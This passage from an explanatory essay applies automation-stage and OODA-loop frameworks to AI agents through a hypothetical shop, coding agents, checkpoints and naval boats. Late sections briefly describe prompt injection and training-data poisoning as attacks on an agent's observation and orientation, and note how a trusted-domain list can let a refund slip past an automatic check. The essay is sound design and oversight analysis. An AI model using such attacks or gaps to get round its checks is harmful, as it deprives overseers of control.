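| 4 | Also chooses a remedy | Carries out that remedy or a different one |
| 5 | Also carries out the remedy | Watches, and can stop or reverse it |

The researchers could record one agent's work on every complaint in advance and show each group only the parts it needed. The quality of the agent's work would then be the same for every group. All the clerks could open the original records, so those in later groups could check the agent if they chose to.

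After several dozen correct cases, the agent would make one plausible mistake, such as diagnosing a duplicate charge when the customer had bought two $48 lamps. Groups 3 to 5 would receive this wrong diagnosis, and the researchers would measure how many clerks noticed it and how long they took. Group 1 would handle the same complaint without the agent, to show how often clerks make the mistake themselves. To include group 2, the researchers could run a second version in which the agent failed to find one of the two orders.

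Later, the agent would stop working, and everyone would handle the same new complaints by hand. This would measure how well clerks return to manual work separately from how well they notice errors, since they might do badly on one and well on the other.

The lumberjack effect predicts that clerks in the later groups would work faster while the agent was right, but catch fewer mistakes and do worse after it stopped. If Wickens is right about the boundary between analysis and decision, the largest drop should come between groups 3 and 4. If the results instead match the space capsule experiment, clerks in groups 3 to 5 would accept the wrong diagnosis about equally often.

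Each clerk can be surprised only once, so the experiment would need many people. The researchers would need about 80 clerks in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share who noticed the mistake. Anthropic recruited more than enough testers for that, although experienced billing clerks would be harder to find. Repeating the manual test after several months of daily use would also show whether the clerks had lost skills.

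## How can the four stages be used to describe and design agents?

The five groups of clerks in that experiment differ in how many stages the agent takes over. This setup assumes that stages describe an agent well, but some human-factors researchers doubt that they describe even an autopilot well.

### Doubts about levels in design

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the question in 2018. David Kaber, who had helped devise an earlier set of levels, wrote the lead paper. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed: that designers should never use some levels, that levels do not show who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question.

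Kaber (2019) wanted to repair the approach rather than abandon it. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* explains that designers need detailed descriptions of how each level affects people's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. Good predictions would require large amounts of data on human performance, and they agreed with an author who wrote in 1985 that such data would probably never exist. They also cited a 2013 report on airlines that had defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. Several airlines later concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software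 architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

The silence at the workshop is only an anecdote. The airlines' experience is better evidence, but it counts more against a single ladder than against a stage profile, which can record combinations. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that researchers could use several hierarchies, one for each stage or function, but feared this would lead to a separate description of every system and no general predictions.

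Sheridan, who had published the ten-point scale with Verplank 40 years earlier, wrote in the same issue that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable. He expected the design of large systems to continue to depend mostly on "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object to dividing up the work and argue that designers should start from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine rely on each other during a task. In the shop, a stage profile might record that the agent diagnoses a complaint and the clerk chooses the remedy. Designers analyzing interdependence would also ask what each needs from the other. The agent may need the clerk to tell it that a colleague promised the customer a credit. The clerk needs to know which records the agent didn't open. If the bank reverses a charge halfway through,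 whichever of them finds out first needs a way to tell the other.

These are real gaps in the profile, and several of the failures in agent teams came from this kind of missing information. But the analysis requires a planned workflow and a good idea of what the agent can do, and a manager still deciding whether to buy an agent may have neither.

### What a simple scheme can predict

In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's concerns. He did both in a later talk for NASA, reducing the four stages to two and adding that transparency, which helps people understand what the automation is doing, can reduce the problems that a higher degree of automation causes.

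Even in its simplified form, the scheme predicts the direction of the disputed lumberjack effect, though not its size. A designer can use this prediction before there is a system to test.

The plan-editing experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju allows a rough check of Wickens's predictions with a language-model agent. People who simply let the assistant work had a more automated system than people who could only edit the plan. The more automated group did better on all three tasks with good plans, as Wickens would expect. It should have done worse on the three with flawed plans, but it did worse only on the currency exchange and did better on the credit card debt and the television repair. This is a weak test because the flawed plans often worked anyway, but it supports the predicted benefit more than the predicted harm.

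Kaber's 2019 slides suggest using levels and degree of automation to develop the first concept, then Johnson's method for detailed design and for testing prototypes. Jamieson and Skraaning had complained that levels may not survive beyond the conceptual phase, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. However, Kaber would return to degree of automation during detailed design, to look for other ways of dividing the work in case the automation fails.

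### Four profiles for one job

A stage profile can at least serve as a rough first description of an agent. Suppose the developer wants to find out why the checkout charges some customers twice and fix the problem. She could use any of four systems. The numbers for decision selection come from Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| System | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
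|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with search | Medium: it searches the web, and she finds and pastes in the code | Medium: it suggests causes, and she tests them | 4: it suggests a fix | None |
| Deep research assistant | High: it reads the files she connects and many web pages | High: it reports the likely cause | 4: it recommends a fix | None |
| Coding agent with plan approval | High: it explores the project | High: it diagnoses the fault | 5: it acts on its plan if she approves | High |
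| The same agent without approval | High | High | 7 or above: it acts, and she may find out afterwards | High |

Each system is at least as automated as the one above it at every stage, and more automated at one or more. All six pairs can therefore be ranked by degree of automation. The two versions of the coding agent make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in decision selection.

A small change in how the developer works can make the coding agent and the research assistant impossible to rank without a rule for weighing early stages against later ones. If she finds the faulty file and the cause herself, then asks the agent to plan and make the repair, the agent does almost none of the acquisition or analysis but still carries out the change. The research assistant does both early stages and changes nothing. The same problem arises with the program that only diagnoses and the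 one that only lists treatments.

Another pair of systems is harder to rank because both share the decision stage with her. With one, she approves the plan and lets the edits run, which gives her more say over the approach. With the other, she skips the plan and reviews each edit, which gives her more say over the details. A profile records only one level for decision selection.

Recent schemes for AI agents often avoid these difficulties by returning to a single ladder. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the four-stage model but adopts five levels based on the user's role, which rise from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. At the consultant level, the agent leads the work and asks the user about preferences, which describes a deep research assistant fairly well. A coding agent that plans and edits together with the developer would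 be one step lower, at the collaborator level. The ladder therefore ranks the research assistant, which can only write a report, above the coding agent, which can change how the shop charges its customers. Because the framework calls for stricter controls at higher levels, a company that looked only at the ladder would control the research assistant more strictly than the coding agent.

The ladder in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats judging which data sources are more reliable as an action, one that an agent at the operator level should not take unless the user asks. A profile can hide this judgement by including it in the early stages.

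### The profile depends on the scale

The problem with reviewing plans or edits arises because a job contains choices of very different sizes. Who decides depends on which choice a designer is looking at.

| Scale | A choice at that scale | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's year | Whether to repair the checkout or replace it | The manager |
| One job | Which repair to make | The agent proposes it and the developer approves |
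| One pass through the loop | Which file to open next, or how to define a duplicate payment | The agent |
| One web search | Which pages to list first | The search engine |

The developer makes the decisions for the job as a whole, at least those the plan spells out, while the agent performs all four stages within each pass. Both descriptions are correct. For the manager who decided to repair the checkout, even the diagnosis is part of carrying out that decision.

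*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), a Schneier on Security essay co-written with Barath Raghavan, points out that each tool an agent uses has its own nested decision loop, which can interleave and race with the others.

Older machines had inner cycles too. An infusion pump measures its own flow and adjusts its motor automatically. But its designers decided in advance which adjustments were possible, so a hospital could safely ignore them and classify the pump as action implementation. An agent's inner cycle can include a choice that nobody anticipated, such as rejecting any second payment of the same amount.

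*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) makes a similar argument about military agents that combine data from many sensors. In its example, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks the agent to work out which. The agent can direct more sensors at the trucks, decide which readings to trust and stop when it is confident enough. In the mission as a whole, the agent only acquires and analyses information, and a person still decides what to do about the truck. Davidovic argues that the person's judgement has little effect by then, because the agent has taken over the initiative and the interpretation. She concludes that some agents of this kind cannot justifiably be used in lethal operations.

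This argument concerns systems that militaries are likely to build rather than existing ones, and Davidovic notes that it is unclear how far such uses have gone. A commander who can inspect the raw images also keeps more control than one who sees only the system's answer. Still, the case shows why anyone recording that a person holds the decision stage also has to state which decision that person makes.

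### Placing checkpoints by effect

The developer can't review every pass, so she needs a way to pick out the ones that matter. Coding agents increasingly do this by checking what a tool call would do. Anthropic says the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode aims to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. An organisation can list the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts so that the check stops blocking routine internal work. According to Anthropic's instructions, rules that forbid a call or require a person's approval apply before the check. A sandbox also limits what the agent's actions can reach, whether or not its permissions require it to ask first.

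Classifying calls by their effect captures differences that the stages miss. Saving a file and sending a refund are both action implementation, but only the first is easy to undo. Reading a local file and querying a third-party website are both information acquisition, but only the query sends data outside the shop's systems. Effect can also be judged for each call, where the harness can enforce a rule, and nobody has to separate analysis from decision in the model's text.

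But some important choices have almost no immediate effect, such as the rule that turns away a customer buying a second lamp. The harm begins only when the shop deploys the program, and by then the rule is one line among hundreds. A research report that leaves out the best courier changes nothing on any computer, so this kind of check wouldn't stop it either. Designers can use the stages to notice both cases by asking who interpreted the evidence and who chose.

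The two approaches also protect against different problems. A checkpoint on irreversible calls limits the damage a mistake can do before a person notices it, but it does little to help her notice. Giving her the decision stage is meant to keep her informed, although the evidence that it does is mixed.

The categories also require judgement. If the shop lists its payment service as a trusted domain, the check no longer treats a refund as a call to an outside system, even though the money leaves the shop. The check might still block the refund as irreversible, but always requiring a clerk's approval for the refund tool would be safer than relying on that.

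### Observe, orient, decide, act

Another alternative is to start from a cycle. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described how fighter pilots repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act. The four steps of this OODA loop look much like the four stages. NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski compared the two in 2003 while designing flight-management software for a crewed spacecraft. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, they chose Boyd's version because it added feedback and implicit control. Feedback means that a decision may lead to a new observation or more analysis instead of an action. Implicit control covers processes that keep running in the background until someone intervenes, such as the software that steers the spacecraft.

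Both apply well to agents. An agent's best decision may be to do another lookup, as with the pending charge, but a stage profile can't show that return to an earlier step. Auto mode resembles implicit control because the agent continues unless a person or a check stops it.

Proud and colleagues gave each step its own scale of eight levels and set the level separately for each function of the software. Their scales also record how much the person can see. At level 7 for "observe", the computer gathers, filters and prioritises data and shows the person only that it is running. An agent that reads forty files while showing only a progress indicator would be at that level, even if the developer approves everything it does afterwards. In the four-stage profile, both this agent and one that lists every file it opened and why would be "high".

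The cycle does not solve the problem of separating analysis from decision, and it also moves the boundary between them. Proud and colleagues count listing options as part of "orient", while Sheridan and Verplank's scale treats it as a low level of decision selection. If the refund agent writes that the shop could offer a refund or store credit, that is analysis under the first scheme and part of the decision under the second.

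Researchers also use the steps loosely. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) maps six kinds of language-model system onto the loop. It places a model that only classifies or summarises text at "act", because the model produces a response. In the four-stage model, summarising is information analysis, and the person who reads the summary still makes the decision and carries it out. A designer who wants to know what is left for a person to do would learn more from the stages than from the loop.

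Boyd's loop is more useful than the original four-stage model when somebody is trying to mislead the agent. He developed it for combat, where an opponent tries to disrupt the pilot's decisions. Schneier on Security applies the loop to agents by listing the attacks possible at each step. Hidden instructions can corrupt what the agent observes, and training data poisoned months before anyone gives the agent a task can distort how it orients itself. The four-stage model covers a machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors, but not the possibility that someone might cause those errors deliberately.

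### Combining stages with effects

A designer can combine these schemes. van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, used NASA's table to design controls for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They first built two versions, each using one level of automation at every step, and showed them to two naval experts in a scenario that grew more urgent. Neither version was clearly better throughout, so they built a mixed one. Its system gathers and interprets data largely by itself and ranks possible actions, though the operator can overrule the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but waits for the operator before taking any action that could escalate a conflict.

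Two further experts evaluated the mixed version, and the researchers report that the evaluations favoured different levels for different steps. Four experts are too few to show that the mixed version works better. The researchers describe escalatory actions as needing human approval, but their design also lets these actions go ahead when a visible countdown runs out. This gives the operator a veto, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and an operator who is busy with another boat may approve an attack by doing nothing. However, designers can lock critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution during a mission.

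The shop could build a similar mixture for the checkout, without the countdown. The developer would define a duplicate payment herself. The agent could then explore the project and edit files freely, but a fixed rule would require her approval to deploy the program. She could also ask the agent to consult her if a test contradicts its diagnosis. Only the deployment rule would be a firm limit, because the agent might misapply her definition or fail to recognise a contradiction.
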